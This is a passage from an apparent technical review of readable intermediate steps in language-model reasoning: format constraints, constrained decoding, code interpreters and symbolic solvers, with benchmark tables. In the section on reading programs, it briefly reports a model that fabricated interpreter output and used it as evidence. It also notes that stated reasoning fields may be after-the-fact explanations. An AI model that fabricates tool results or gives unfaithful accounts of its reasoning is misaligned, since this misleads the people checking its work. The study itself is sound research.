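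*A-NeSI* tests systems on adding two numbers written as images of handwritten digits. If a network reads each digit correctly 99% of the time, it reads both numbers correctly with probability 0.99²ᴺ, where N is the number of digits in each. That is 98% for one-digit numbers and 74% for 15-digit numbers. A system that reads the digits and then adds them by rule came close to this, at 98% and 76%. A network without the rule got 97% of the one-digit sums right but none of the 15-digit sums.

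## Prompting experiments: the cost of a required output format

A concept model has a readable step built into its architecture. A developer can require one from a language model by asking for it in the prompt, or by blocking any output that doesn't have the right form. Most experiments on such requirements use formats designed for software, such as JSON, which stores information in named fields, as in `{"answer": 50}`. Their results seem to conflict, partly because "structured output" can mean several different requirements.

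### Three requirements

A developer may require a fixed format only for the final answer, so the model can solve a word problem in ordinary prose and finish with `{"answer": 50}`. A stricter requirement also covers the reasoning, which must then go inside a "reasoning" field and follow JSON's rules about quotation marks and brackets. A developer can also prescribe the content or order of the steps, for example by telling the model to list the known quantities first and check each calculation. This doesn't require a special format, since a prompt can ask for the same content in prose.

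One JSON template can impose all of these at once, sometimes by accident. If the "answer" field comes before the "reasoning" field, the model has to answer before writing any reasoning.

### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding changes the probabilities that a language model gives to each possible next token. It blocks the tokens that would break the required format and scales up the rest:

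new probability of an allowed token = old probability ÷ Z

where Z is the total old probability of all the allowed tokens. Blocked tokens get a probability of zero.

Suppose the format is `{"answer": ...}` with a whole number as the value, and the model has written everything through the colon. It assigns a probability of 60% to "50", which is correct, 10% to "60", and 30% to a quotation mark, which would begin a text answer such as "fifty dollars". The format doesn't allow text, so Z, the total probability of the allowed options, is 0.7. Dividing by Z raises the probabilities of "50" and "60" to 86% and 14%.

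### An early result and a dispute over prompts

*Let Me Speak Freely* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that format requirements significantly reduced accuracy on reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent on grade-school word problems when the prompt asked for ordinary text, JSON of any kind, or JSON with specified fields.

| Model | Text | Any JSON | JSON with specified fields |
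|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 |

Claude's score in the last column varied widely with the wording of the prompt, and about 60% of its JSON outputs on these problems could not be parsed. Some of the drop in its score may therefore reflect broken syntax rather than worse reasoning.

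Another task was to join the last letters of four names. GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse on it in "JSON mode", a setting that ensures valid JSON, than when the prompt merely asked for JSON. In JSON mode, every response gave the answer before the reasoning, which probably explains the drop. On classification tasks, JSON mode often did as well as free text or better. It clearly improved Gemini's choices among 49 possible diagnoses, perhaps because the format left fewer ways to give an invalid answer.

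In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected that Tam and colleagues used different prompts for text and for JSON. One of the JSON prompts told the model to use a tool, but didn't name the tool, mention JSON or list the fields. Kurt wrote the reply for .txt, which sells software for structured generation and published the reply in November 2024.

Kurt then gave Llama 3 8B the same JSON prompt with and without constrained decoding. Accuracy on the last-letter task was 77% with it and 73% without. The constraint also required exactly four capital letters, which rules out some wrong answers, so the gain may not come from JSON itself. The comparison can't show whether asking for JSON lowers accuracy, because both conditions asked for it. Kurt's JSON prompt scored higher than a plain-text prompt, which reached 66%, but those two prompts differed in other ways.

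### Separating the prompt from the decoder

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured the two effects separately. They tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing, and asked for responses in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. On the reasoning tasks, the formats had separate parts for the reasoning and the answer. Each model's free-text responses were the baseline, and a correct answer counted even if the model broke the format.

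Testing the six open-weight models on three reasoning tasks in four formats, with and without constrained decoding, gave 144 comparisons with the baseline. Accuracy was significantly lower than the baseline in 72 of them and significantly higher in 4. Of the 72 losses, 40 were in mathematics, 26 in logic and 6 in science. The science test has only 198 questions, so a small loss could easily go undetected.

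The table gives each model's average accuracy on the three reasoning tasks in free text, and the average change in percentage points across formats.

| Model | Free text (%) | Format requested in prompt | Constrained decoding as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
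| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, asking for a format lowered the open-weight models' scores by 3.9 points on average, and adding constrained decoding with the same prompt lowered them by another 1.6. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed one with the request alone. Earlier attempts to reduce the loss had mostly targeted constrained decoding, which checks only whether the next token is allowed and so can steer a model into an output it would otherwise rarely write. For Olmo 3 7B, constrained decoding did nearly double the loss.

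Requesting a format seems to change how much the models write. About 71% of the formatted outputs were shorter than the free-text ones, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Models were most likely to miss a question they had answered correctly in free text when the formatted output was much shorter or much longer. This is only a correlation, and the models sampled each response at random, so some answers would have changed even without the format request.

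Writing quality also fell. Another language model scored Qwen3 8B's writing 13.7 points lower when it wrote in LaTeX. Removing the LaTeX commands before judging still left a loss of 10.1 points, so the markup alone doesn't explain the drop.

Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting models reason first and format afterwards. They tested two ways of doing this, both of which use more computation. In the first, the model answers in free text and a second call converts the answer to the required format. This was significantly more accurate than formatting in one pass in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly less accurate in 2. In the second, the model reasons in a scratchpad before writing the formatted output, which improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and reduced it in 11. The two-call method often beat the free-text baseline as well, by 7 points for Qwen3 8B on science,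 so the second call probably did more than change the format.

Three newer closed models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt merely requested the format. GPT-5.4 nano gained 7 to 14 points on the logic puzzles, where the required reasoning section seems to have made its work more systematic. But constrained decoding in XML cut its mathematics score by 59 points, while its JSON score rose slightly. Under the XML constraint, it began to fill the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". Lee and colleagues suspect that its developers had trained it mainly for constrained JSON.

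Required formats sometimes helped open-weight models for a similar reason. In free text, Olmo 3.1 32B guessed on 16% of the logic puzzles without reasoning, and a required reasoning section prevented this.

### When blocking invalid answers is safe

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that constraining the answer can't lower accuracy if the prompt, the reasoning and the expected format stay the same and the format allows the correct answer.

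Suppose the correct answer consists of T tokens. At step t, after the model has written the earlier tokens correctly, let Zₜ be the total probability of the allowed tokens. Constrained decoding divides the probability of the next correct token by Zₜ. Over the whole answer, this gives

P(correct, constrained) = P(correct, unconstrained) ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Zₜ is at most 1, so the probability of a correct answer stays the same or rises. In the earlier JSON example, it rises from 60% to 60% ÷ 0.7, or about 86%. The result also holds for a model that always picks its most likely token, because if that token is allowed, it remains the most likely after other tokens are blocked.

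The proof assumes that only one exact string counts as correct. Suppose a grader accepts both "50" and "fifty", and the model outputs "50" 20% of the time, "fifty" 50% of the time and "60" 30% of the time. It is right 70% of the time. If the format allows only digits, "fifty" is ruled out, and the model is right 20 ÷ (20 + 30), or 40%, of the time. Nguyen and colleagues give a practical example, in which a model puts valid JSON inside a Markdown code block. If the grader accepts this but the decoder blocks it, the guarantee no longer applies.

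The proof holds the reasoning fixed, so it doesn't cover constraints on the reasoning either. Suppose a model writes a long solution 60% of the time and is right in 90% of those cases. Otherwise it writes a short solution and is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is 74%. A length limit that blocks the long solutions lowers this to 50%, even though every possible answer is still allowed. The effect depends on which lines of reasoning the constraint removes, and developers seldom know this in advance. When Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", accuracy generally improved, but Qwen3.5 4B lost 6.6 points on a set of competition problems.

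Their experiments also show that limiting the possible answers can help more than enforcing a format. Llama 3 8B reasoned in prose and then gave its answer to the last-letter task in JSON. Enforcing JSON left accuracy at 53.6%. Accuracy rose to 71.0% when the answer also had to be exactly four letters long. One model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya", and the four-letter rule corrected this to "oyaa".

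Some of their larger gains reflect strict grading. On grade-school problems with both the reasoning and the answer in JSON, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% without constrained decoding and 86.7% with it. Without it, only 0.2% of the outputs met the required format, and all others were marked wrong. Lee and colleagues accepted correct answers in a broken format, so fixing the syntax could not raise their scores. This difference in grading helps explain why they found a small loss from constrained decoding while the other study found gains.

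### Whether the cost depends on spare capacity

Nguyen and colleagues also compared reasoning inside JSON with a method that Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) had proposed earlier. In that method, the model reasons in prose until it writes a trigger token, and constrained decoding starts only after that token. On grade-school problems, with constrained decoding in both conditions, reasoning inside JSON was less accurate by 12.4 points for the smallest Qwen3 model (1.7 billion parameters), 1.4 points for the 4-billion model and 0.5 points for the 8-billion model. Larger models may have enough capacity to reason and keep track of the format at the same time.

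Fan (2026) argues for this explanation in *Capacity, Not Format*. Fan's JSON template requires the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, an approach, steps with verification, and the final answer. A control prompt requires the same content in prose, which separates the accuracy lost to the prescribed steps from the accuracy lost to JSON. The table gives percentage accuracy on hard competition mathematics.

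| Model | Free reasoning | Prescribed steps in prose | Prescribed steps in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Much of Haiku's loss occurred because 49% of its JSON responses reached the 2,048-token limit before they were complete. With a limit of 8,192, Haiku scored 84.0%, only 4.7 points below free reasoning. GPT-4o mini never reached the 2,048-token limit, and raising it barely improved its score, so the limit doesn't explain that model's loss.

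GPT-4o mini's accuracy also fell as the template grew. It scored 58.3% with a single reasoning field, about the same as with free reasoning in that batch of runs, 47.1% with a moderately detailed template, and 36.3% with the full one. When the models reasoned first and formatted afterwards, they recovered about 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o mini.

These results help explain why Lee and colleagues found no loss of accuracy for the same Haiku model on mathematics. They used simpler templates and allowed 8,192 tokens.

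"Spare capacity" is hard to define apart from the results it is supposed to explain. Haiku and Sonnet are about equally accurate in free text, yet the full template hurt only Haiku. Fan offers token use as an independent sign of capacity: on problems both models solved, Sonnet needed a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665. But Sonnet's resistance to the template is uncertain. When Fan later repeated the full-template test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, compared with 93% in the original batch. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service, since Sonnet's other scores stayed stable.

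Fan also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The model's accuracy was 96.2% with free reasoning and 91.0% in JSON, a difference of seven problems. This fits the idea that a required format lowers even a strong model's accuracy when the task is hard enough, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested models with at most 3 billion parameters, for which the capacity explanation predicts large losses. Ray compared asking for JSON with enforcing a template that had room only for the answer. Enforcing the template lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models by 11.9 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 20.0 at 1.5 billion and 15.3 at 3 billion. The losses don't shrink steadily with size, though the smallest model may have had little accuracy to lose. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, was more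 accurate with the template because it had done so badly when only asked for JSON.

Ray's most surprising result comes from a calendar task in which the 1.5-billion-parameter model filled in the details of a meeting. It was right 91.5% of the time when asked for JSON, but 48.0% of the time when constrained decoding enforced the template. Every output was valid in both conditions. Nearly all the new errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes instead of 30.

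This appears to contradict the proof by Nguyen and colleagues. One possible explanation is that the decoder blocked the JSON string the model would have written. The same meeting can be described with different spacing or a different order of fields, and a decoder may permit only some of these versions. Ray traces the errors to the duration field but doesn't establish why they occurred. SmolLM2's accuracy also changed with the software that ran it, so accuracy can depend on details of the decoder as well as the model's capacity.

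Capacity is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, but token limits, the template and training also matter. GPT-5.4 nano could solve the mathematics problems in constrained JSON but not in constrained XML. A gap in training explains this better than a general lack of capacity does.

### Readable reasoning and machine-readable output

People can read ordinary prose, so most of these experiments compare one readable form of reasoning with another. Like the legibility tax, the format tax that Lee and colleagues describe is the accuracy lost by using a stricter form of reasoning, not by having a readable step. They limit their conclusions to formats that affect only presentation, which excludes code that a computer then runs.

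Some of the largest losses came from formats that left no room for reasoning. In Fan's tests, GPT-4o scored 56.3% on hard mathematics with free-form reasoning, 58.7% in JSON with a reasoning field and 17.0% in JSON with only an answer field. Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy a great deal, but it also gave the model more computation.

A person who wants to check an answer may still need more than free prose, such as a list of the known values and a verification of each step. Fan's prose control comes closest to measuring the accuracy lost to that requirement, at 0.3 points for Sonnet, 8.0 for Haiku and 8.6 for GPT-4o mini. All of this evidence comes from a single mathematics test.

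Formatting the response afterwards can preserve readable intermediate steps if the developer keeps the original prose and shows it to the user. With a hidden scratchpad, the user may see only the formatted "reasoning" field, which the model writes after working on the problem. That field could be an after-the-fact explanation, and none of these experiments edited it to see whether the answer changed.

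## Execution experiments: why programs as steps can raise accuracy

Writing reasoning steps as a program can change how a system reaches its answer, because an interpreter can run the program, whereas a format like JSON changes only how a language model presents its reasoning. In program-aided reasoning, a model reads a problem and writes a short program, and the program's output is the answer.

### A word problem as a program

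Suppose a bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. To find out how many loaves it has left, a model could write:

```
baked = 200
sold = 93 + 39
returned = 6
left = baked - sold + returned
```

A Python interpreter runs the four lines and returns 74, so the model does no arithmetic itself. With written reasoning, the model also has to do the arithmetic, and it can make mistakes there even after choosing the right steps.

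*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) tested this method with Codex, a language model trained on both text and code. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy was 72.0% with programs and 65.6% with chain of thought. The researchers then replaced one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell to 61.2% with programs and to 23.1% with chain of thought. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the model wrote nearly the same reasoning for the small and the large numbers, so most of the new errors seem to have been in the arithmetic.

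They also had Codex answer without any steps, the closest of their tests to an end-to-end model, and it got 19.7% of the original problems right. Both kinds of readable step therefore raised accuracy a great deal, though they also gave the model more computation. Prose steps did not always help. On a task that involved repeating words according to instructions, such as saying "duck" four times with a "quack" halfway through, Codex scored 81.3% with no steps, 68.8% with prose and 90.6% with programs.

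With a majority vote over 40 attempts per problem, the gap on ordinary word problems was small. Programs scored 80.4% and prose scored 78.0%.

Wenhu Chen and three colleagues developed a similar method, Program of Thoughts, in parallel. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) credits both groups with introducing the approach.

### Separating the form from the interpreter

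A program has a stricter form than prose, because every quantity needs a name and a value. An interpreter can also run it. Either difference could raise accuracy. Gao and colleagues found that meaningful variable names were critical, which hints that the form matters. An interpreter ignores what the names mean, so they must have helped the model write the program. *When Do Program-of-Thoughts Work for Reasoning?* (2023) reports that a model trained on 1,700 solutions written as code did better on four datasets than one trained on the same solutions in prose. The paper gives both the structure of code and its execution as reasons, but the experiment doesn't separate them.

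Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* They gave six models 1,113 problems from 40 algorithmic tasks, including arithmetic, sorting and finding shortest paths. Each problem had a single answer that a computer could check. They compared three conditions:

- Prose: the model reasons in words, and the prompt forbids code.
- Simulated code: the model writes a Python program, works through it in words as if it were running it, and gives an answer.
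- Executed code: Python runs the same program that the model wrote for the simulation.

Average accuracy was 17.2% for prose, 17.4% for simulated code and 48.8% for executed code. The language model executes the steps in both prose and simulated code, so any difference between those two would come from the form of the steps. The 31.4-point gap between simulated and executed code must come from the executor, because the program is the same.

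The researchers used the same problems in all three conditions, so they could compare results problem by problem. Simulated code beat prose by 0.15 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.30 to +0.61), so writing the steps as code instead of prose made little difference on average. Executed code beat simulated code by 31.5 points (95% confidence interval 29.2 to 33.7). The researchers calculated these intervals by resampling whole problems, so that repeated runs on one problem didn't count as independent evidence.

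The problem-by-problem comparison also shows how often each executor succeeded where the other failed. The table gives percentages of all attempts.

| | Execution right | Execution wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation right | 15.8 | 1.6 |
| Simulation wrong | 33.1 | 49.5 |

The net gain from execution is 33.1 − 1.6, or 31.5 points. A language model could do better than Python by noticing a bug and answering correctly anyway, but this happened in at most 1.6% of attempts. The true rate may be lower, because a model can also ignore its program and answer directly from the question.

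In this setting, writing the steps as code does not itself lower accuracy, and accuracy rises because a reliable executor can run the code. The advantage ranged from 23.5 to 36.9 points across all six models.

The evidence that form doesn't matter is somewhat weaker than the narrow interval suggests. All three conditions scored 0% on ten of the 40 tasks, so those tasks can't show whether form matters. All the conditions also returned their output as JSON, which may have made the prose condition less accurate than free prose would be.

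In a further test, Tong and colleagues translated programs into prose and gave a model the translation along with the question. Overall, the translations helped about as much as reasoning originally written in prose. But for Claude Haiku 4.5, accuracy was 4.5 to 13.3 points lower with the translations, depending on how many examples the translation prompt contained. Either the programs lacked something useful or the translation left it out.

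### Why simulating a program is hard

A three-line program can loop a million times, but a model that simulates it faithfully has to write out every pass. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) develops this into a formal argument that, for any fixed limit on text length, a model with an interpreter can carry out some computations that a text-only model can't. Small errors also accumulate, as they did in the Sudoku task, and can make the result wrong well before the model reaches such a limit.

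*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) measures how accuracy falls as the computation gets longer. In its task, a model reconstructs a hidden formula one term at a time. Each term is true when three particular switches out of 12 are all on, and the formula outputs "yes" when an odd number of the active terms are true. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 examples, each showing the switches, the active terms and the output. To identify the next term, it has to work out what the known terms contribute to each example and remove that contribution. A random guess would be right one time in 220.

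Without a code interpreter, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all ten problems with 15 known terms, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved six. With 127 known terms, each solved 3 out of 100. When the models could run code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 50 problems of that length and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 49. With 255 known terms, both were almost always wrong without an interpreter and right on nearly every completed attempt with one.

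Koplow and colleagues also tested whether models could solve a step without running code if they could see a program that had solved the previous step. Two smaller models first solved a step by running code. The researchers then gave them the next step, left the successful program and its output in the conversation, and told them they could no longer run code. Neither model got more than 0.4% right, even after three chances to revise its answer. This agrees with Tong and colleagues' result, which came from a different task.

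### Whether the gain lasts as models improve

Better models make fewer arithmetic mistakes, so an interpreter might matter less to them. Tong and colleagues' main experiment used mostly small or older models, but they also tested two stronger ones on a sample of 350 problems. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% with prose, 41.4% with simulated code and 54.0% with executed code, a much smaller gain than in the main experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7%, 73.4% and 77.5% in the same conditions, but these figures cover 330, 158 and 138 responses. Because the sets of problems differ, the apparent benefit of simulated code for Opus may not be real.

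In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) tested seven models with and without a code interpreter on 1,000 competition mathematics problems. They chose problems for which code is useful but not sufficient. The interpreter raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%, though one model, GPT-4.1 mini, lost 1.3 points.

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) covers harder mathematics, with 100 research-level questions collected from 49 mathematicians. The table shows the percentage of problems that some of the newer models solved in each of these experiments.

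| Model | Problems | No interpreter | With interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Competition mathematics | 45.4 | 45.7 |
| GPT-5 | Competition mathematics | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| o4-mini | Competition mathematics | 45.1 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Algorithmic tasks | 42.6 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Research mathematics | 68 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Hidden formula, 127 known terms | 3 | 98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hidden formula, 127 known terms | 3 | 100 |

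The gain persists, but it depends more on the task than on how new the model is. It is largest when the answer requires a long, exact calculation and smallest when the difficult part is finding an argument. The research mathematics result probably overstates the effect of the interpreter, because GPT-5.6 Sol also ran at a higher effort setting when it had the interpreter. Without the interpreter, the model often used up its token budget on repeated web searches and gave no answer to 16 questions.

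To benefit from running code, a model must also use it selectively. In early runs for the same benchmark, models from spring 2026 generally did worse with code because they attempted brute-force computations that ended in timeouts and errors. Stump and colleagues report that the models they tested in September balanced code and reasoning much better.

Interpreters now help with some problems that don't look like calculation. *Self-Evolving Code-with-Image Reasoning* (2026) gave models image problems and a general-purpose interpreter, but no special vision tools. One 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 8.6% to 32.6%. Without code, none of the tested models scored above 25%, even with long reasoning.

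### Programs that run but answer the wrong question

An interpreter guarantees that the answer follows from the program, but not that the program represents the problem correctly. In Gao and colleagues' bakery example, the model using chain of thought did the arithmetic correctly but subtracted the six returned loaves instead of adding them, and answered 62. A program with the same mistake would run without an error and also return 62.

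In Tong and colleagues' executed-code condition, 70% of the programs that failed ran and gave a wrong answer, 9% had a syntax error, 12% crashed and 9% ran out of time. Crashes and syntax errors at least show that something is wrong. Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, found that broken code could even help, because the error message led the model to rethink its solution, while code that ran with faulty logic could mislead it. Their models call the interpreter mid-reasoning and continue from its output, so a wrong result can affect every later step.

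Some problems are also hard to turn into code. Geometry benefited least of the four types of mathematics problem that Bai and colleagues compared. Tasks such as judging a person's emotions or summarising a text may have no useful program.

When developers require a program, a model can still reason in words and put the conclusion into code. *Once Upon an Input* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model has to count the large objects in a picture that are both in front of a cyan object and behind a brown ball. The model starts its program with two counts set to zero, one for each condition. It then reasons about the picture in the program's comments, sets the counts to 2 and 1, and adds them. The interpreter does only the addition, which it gets right, returning 3. But the model was wrong to add the counts. The right answer is 1, because only one object meets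 both conditions.

Stein and colleagues found that more than half of the Program of Thoughts outputs from Gemini 2.0 Flash had the answer written directly into the program, even on tasks that suited code. A person who sees such a program may think that running it worked out the answer, when the language model did nearly all the reasoning.

### Choosing between code and prose

If code helps with only some problems, a system could choose when to use it, but models don't always choose well. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, let GPT-4o choose whether to use its code interpreter for multiplication. It correctly multiplied small numbers in text and very large ones with code, but for numbers in between it often relied on text and got the answer wrong. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, used code as soon as the problems became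 slightly complex and got every one right.

Telling a model to use code does not always raise accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that in the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, models told to always use code did no better than models told to always use text, and sometimes did worse. A good program for this game tries every combination, but GPT-4o mini sometimes wrote programs that checked one guess at a time, which is little better than guessing in prose. Across 14 tasks and six models, none of the methods tested was consistently best.

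Stein and colleagues' method, per-instance program synthesis (PIPS), makes the choice before the model starts solving the problem.

1. The model rates itself on ten questions, such as how easily it could state the problem formally and how likely a program would be to run.
2. A small classifier uses the ratings to choose code or prose.
3. If it chooses code, the model first extracts the relevant facts from the text or image into a structured list, then writes a program that takes this list as its input.
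4. An evaluator checks the program for problems such as written-in answers, syntax errors and unfinished parts, and the model revises it if necessary.

PIPS had a higher harmonic mean accuracy than Program of Thoughts across 30 sets of problems, by 8.6 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash, 5.7 with o4-mini and 0.8 with GPT-4.1 mini. The harmonic mean gives most weight to the tasks where a model does worst.

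Choosing between the two methods accounted for only a little over 2 points of the Gemini improvement. The choice affects the result only when exactly one method would give the right answer, which was true of 24.8% of problems. PIPS chose correctly in 65.3% of those cases, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Its wrong choices led to wrong answers on about 9% of all problems, so a better way of choosing could still raise accuracy substantially.

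PIPS commits to one method for the whole problem, while many newer models alternate between prose and code, which makes it harder to tell which one produced the answer. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) checks whether a model's final answer appears in the output of any program it ran, and reports that for several models a large share of answers do not. An answer can therefore reach the user through the prose between programs without depending on the code. The paper's model, THINC, leaves out this prose, so its answer has to come from the interpreter's output.

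### Whether people can read the programs

Someone checking the bakery program can skip the arithmetic and just compare its four lines with the story, but only if they know that Python ran it. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes a model that had learned to solve problems only with an interpreter. When the researchers took the interpreter away, the model still wrote a Python program, made up its output and used that output as evidence.

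There is some direct evidence that people can find mistakes in short programs. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 undergraduates to find any wrong step in solutions to grade-school problems. Students who saw the steps as lines of simplified code, with controls for moving through them, located the wrong step 80.1% of the time, compared with 66.1% for students who saw plain prose. But students who saw prose with similar controls and highlighting reached 79.3%, so most of the benefit probably came from the interface rather than the code. Some participants who weren't used to code may also have found it harder to follow.

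Those solutions had only four to seven steps, so the study can't show whether people would find a mistake in a program with hundreds of lines. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that they would. Most of the scientists interviewed were confident that they could check generated code, but their logs contained several cases where they had failed to do so, including some where they had asked for a program with several steps at once.

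A program can also be easy to read without justifying its answer. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues describe a model that had to find the smallest value of an expression. It derived the minimum step by step when it had no interpreter, but when it had one, it evaluated the expression at many points and reported the smallest result. Both answers were correct, but checking some points doesn't rule out a smaller value elsewhere. Using only problems that the models solved, the researchers had GPT-5 judge which solution contained fewer reasoning errors. It preferred the solution written without an interpreter in 52.4% of comparisons on average, and for most models this preference grew as they ran more code.

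## Solver experiments: symbolic plans and logical formulas

A Python program spells out how to compute an answer, whereas a planning language or a logic only describes the problem and leaves a separate program, called a solver, to search for the answer. A language model translates the user's text into the formal language, and this translation is the readable step that the solver executes. Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* that this approach is appealing because small mistakes in a language model's reasoning can add up over many steps, and a solver replaces many of those steps at once.

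### A three-block problem

The standard planning language is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file defines the available actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal.

Suppose a blue block is on top of a red one, with a green block beside them on the table. Someone wants a tower with red on top, green in the middle and blue at the bottom. The main part of the problem file is:

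```
(:objects red green blue)
(:init (on blue red) (on-table red) (on-table green)
       (clear blue) (clear green) (arm-empty))
(:goal (and (on red green) (on green blue)))
```

"Clear" means that nothing is on top of the block. Any fact missing from the starting list counts as false.

The domain file has four actions: pickup, putdown, stack and unstack. The action pickup(x) has three preconditions: x is clear, x is on the table and the robot arm is empty. After the action, the arm holds x and all three preconditions are false. The arm can't start with pickup(red) because the blue block is in the way.

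The solver, here called a planner, searches through sequences of allowed actions, updating the facts after each action, until the goal holds. The shortest plan has six steps: unstack(blue, red), putdown(blue), pickup(green), stack(green, blue), pickup(red), stack(red, green).

Logic solvers work in a similar way. "The blue book is to the right of the yellow book" becomes blue > yellow, where each colour stands for that book's position on the shelf. The solver then finds positions that satisfy every such statement.

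### Three sources of error

The translation can be wrong. If the model leaves out "clear green", the arm can never pick up the green block, and the planner reports that no plan exists, which at least reveals a problem. But if the model writes the goal upside down, with blue on green and green on red, the planner returns a valid six-step plan for the wrong tower. The planner never receives the user's sentence, so it can guarantee only that the plan reaches the goal in the file.

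The formal language may also be unable to express a fact. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) mentions a numerical constraint on blocks that PDDL can't express, so the model has to rework it into ordinary facts before the planner can use it. Standard logic has no direct way to write "the shop is usually open on Sundays", because it treats every statement as either true or false.

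Finally, the search can run out of time. The number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of facts, so a planner may fail even when the translation is correct.

### LLM+P and Logic-LM

Two systems from 2023 made this approach well known. In *LLM+P*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write PDDL problem files for 20 tasks in each of seven domains. A person supplied the domain file and one worked example. The researchers used a planner that guarantees the best possible plan, with a 200-second limit. Where it timed out, they also reported results from a planner without that guarantee. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

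| Domain | GPT-4 planning directly, any correct plan | LLM+P, optimal planner | LLM+P, other planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 30 | 90 | – |
| Moving objects between rooms | 50 | 95 | 100 |
| Storing crates | 25 | 85 | – |
| Mixing cocktails | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Changing tyres | 15 | 10 | 90 |
| Building with blocks (Termes) | 0 | 20 | – |
| Painting floor tiles | 0 | 0 | – |

On the cocktail tasks, the failures came entirely from the search. The translations were good enough for one planner to solve every task, but the optimal planner usually ran out of time. On the floor-tile tasks, the translations failed, for instance by leaving out which tiles are connected. Without the worked example, LLM+P solved no tasks in any domain.

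*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) did the same for logic questions. When a formula had a grammar error, the system used chain of thought instead. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Logic-LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (deduction about fictional characters) | 77.4 | 98.8 | 83.2 |
| ProofWriter (deduction) | 52.7 | 68.1 | 79.7 |
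| FOLIO (expert-written logic) | 69.1 | 70.6 | 78.9 |
| LogicalDeduction (ordering objects) | 71.3 | 75.3 | 87.6 |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission test) | 33.3 | 35.1 | 43.0 |

On average, Logic-LM was 13.7 points more accurate than direct answers and 4.9 points more accurate than chain of thought. It did worse than chain of thought only on PrOntoQA, where all of GPT-4's formulas ran but about 17% gave the wrong answer, compared with about 1% for chain of thought. On the law school questions, only a third of the formulas ran, so most of Logic-LM's answers came from chain of thought.

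Error messages from the solver helped GPT-4 correct the grammar of its formulas but not their meaning. When Pan and colleagues sent these messages back to GPT-4, the share of FOLIO formulas that ran rose from 79.9% to 85.8%, but accuracy among the formulas that ran fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. In one case, GPT-4 had confused "above" with "below", which still produces a grammatical formula.

### Reasoning models that plan directly

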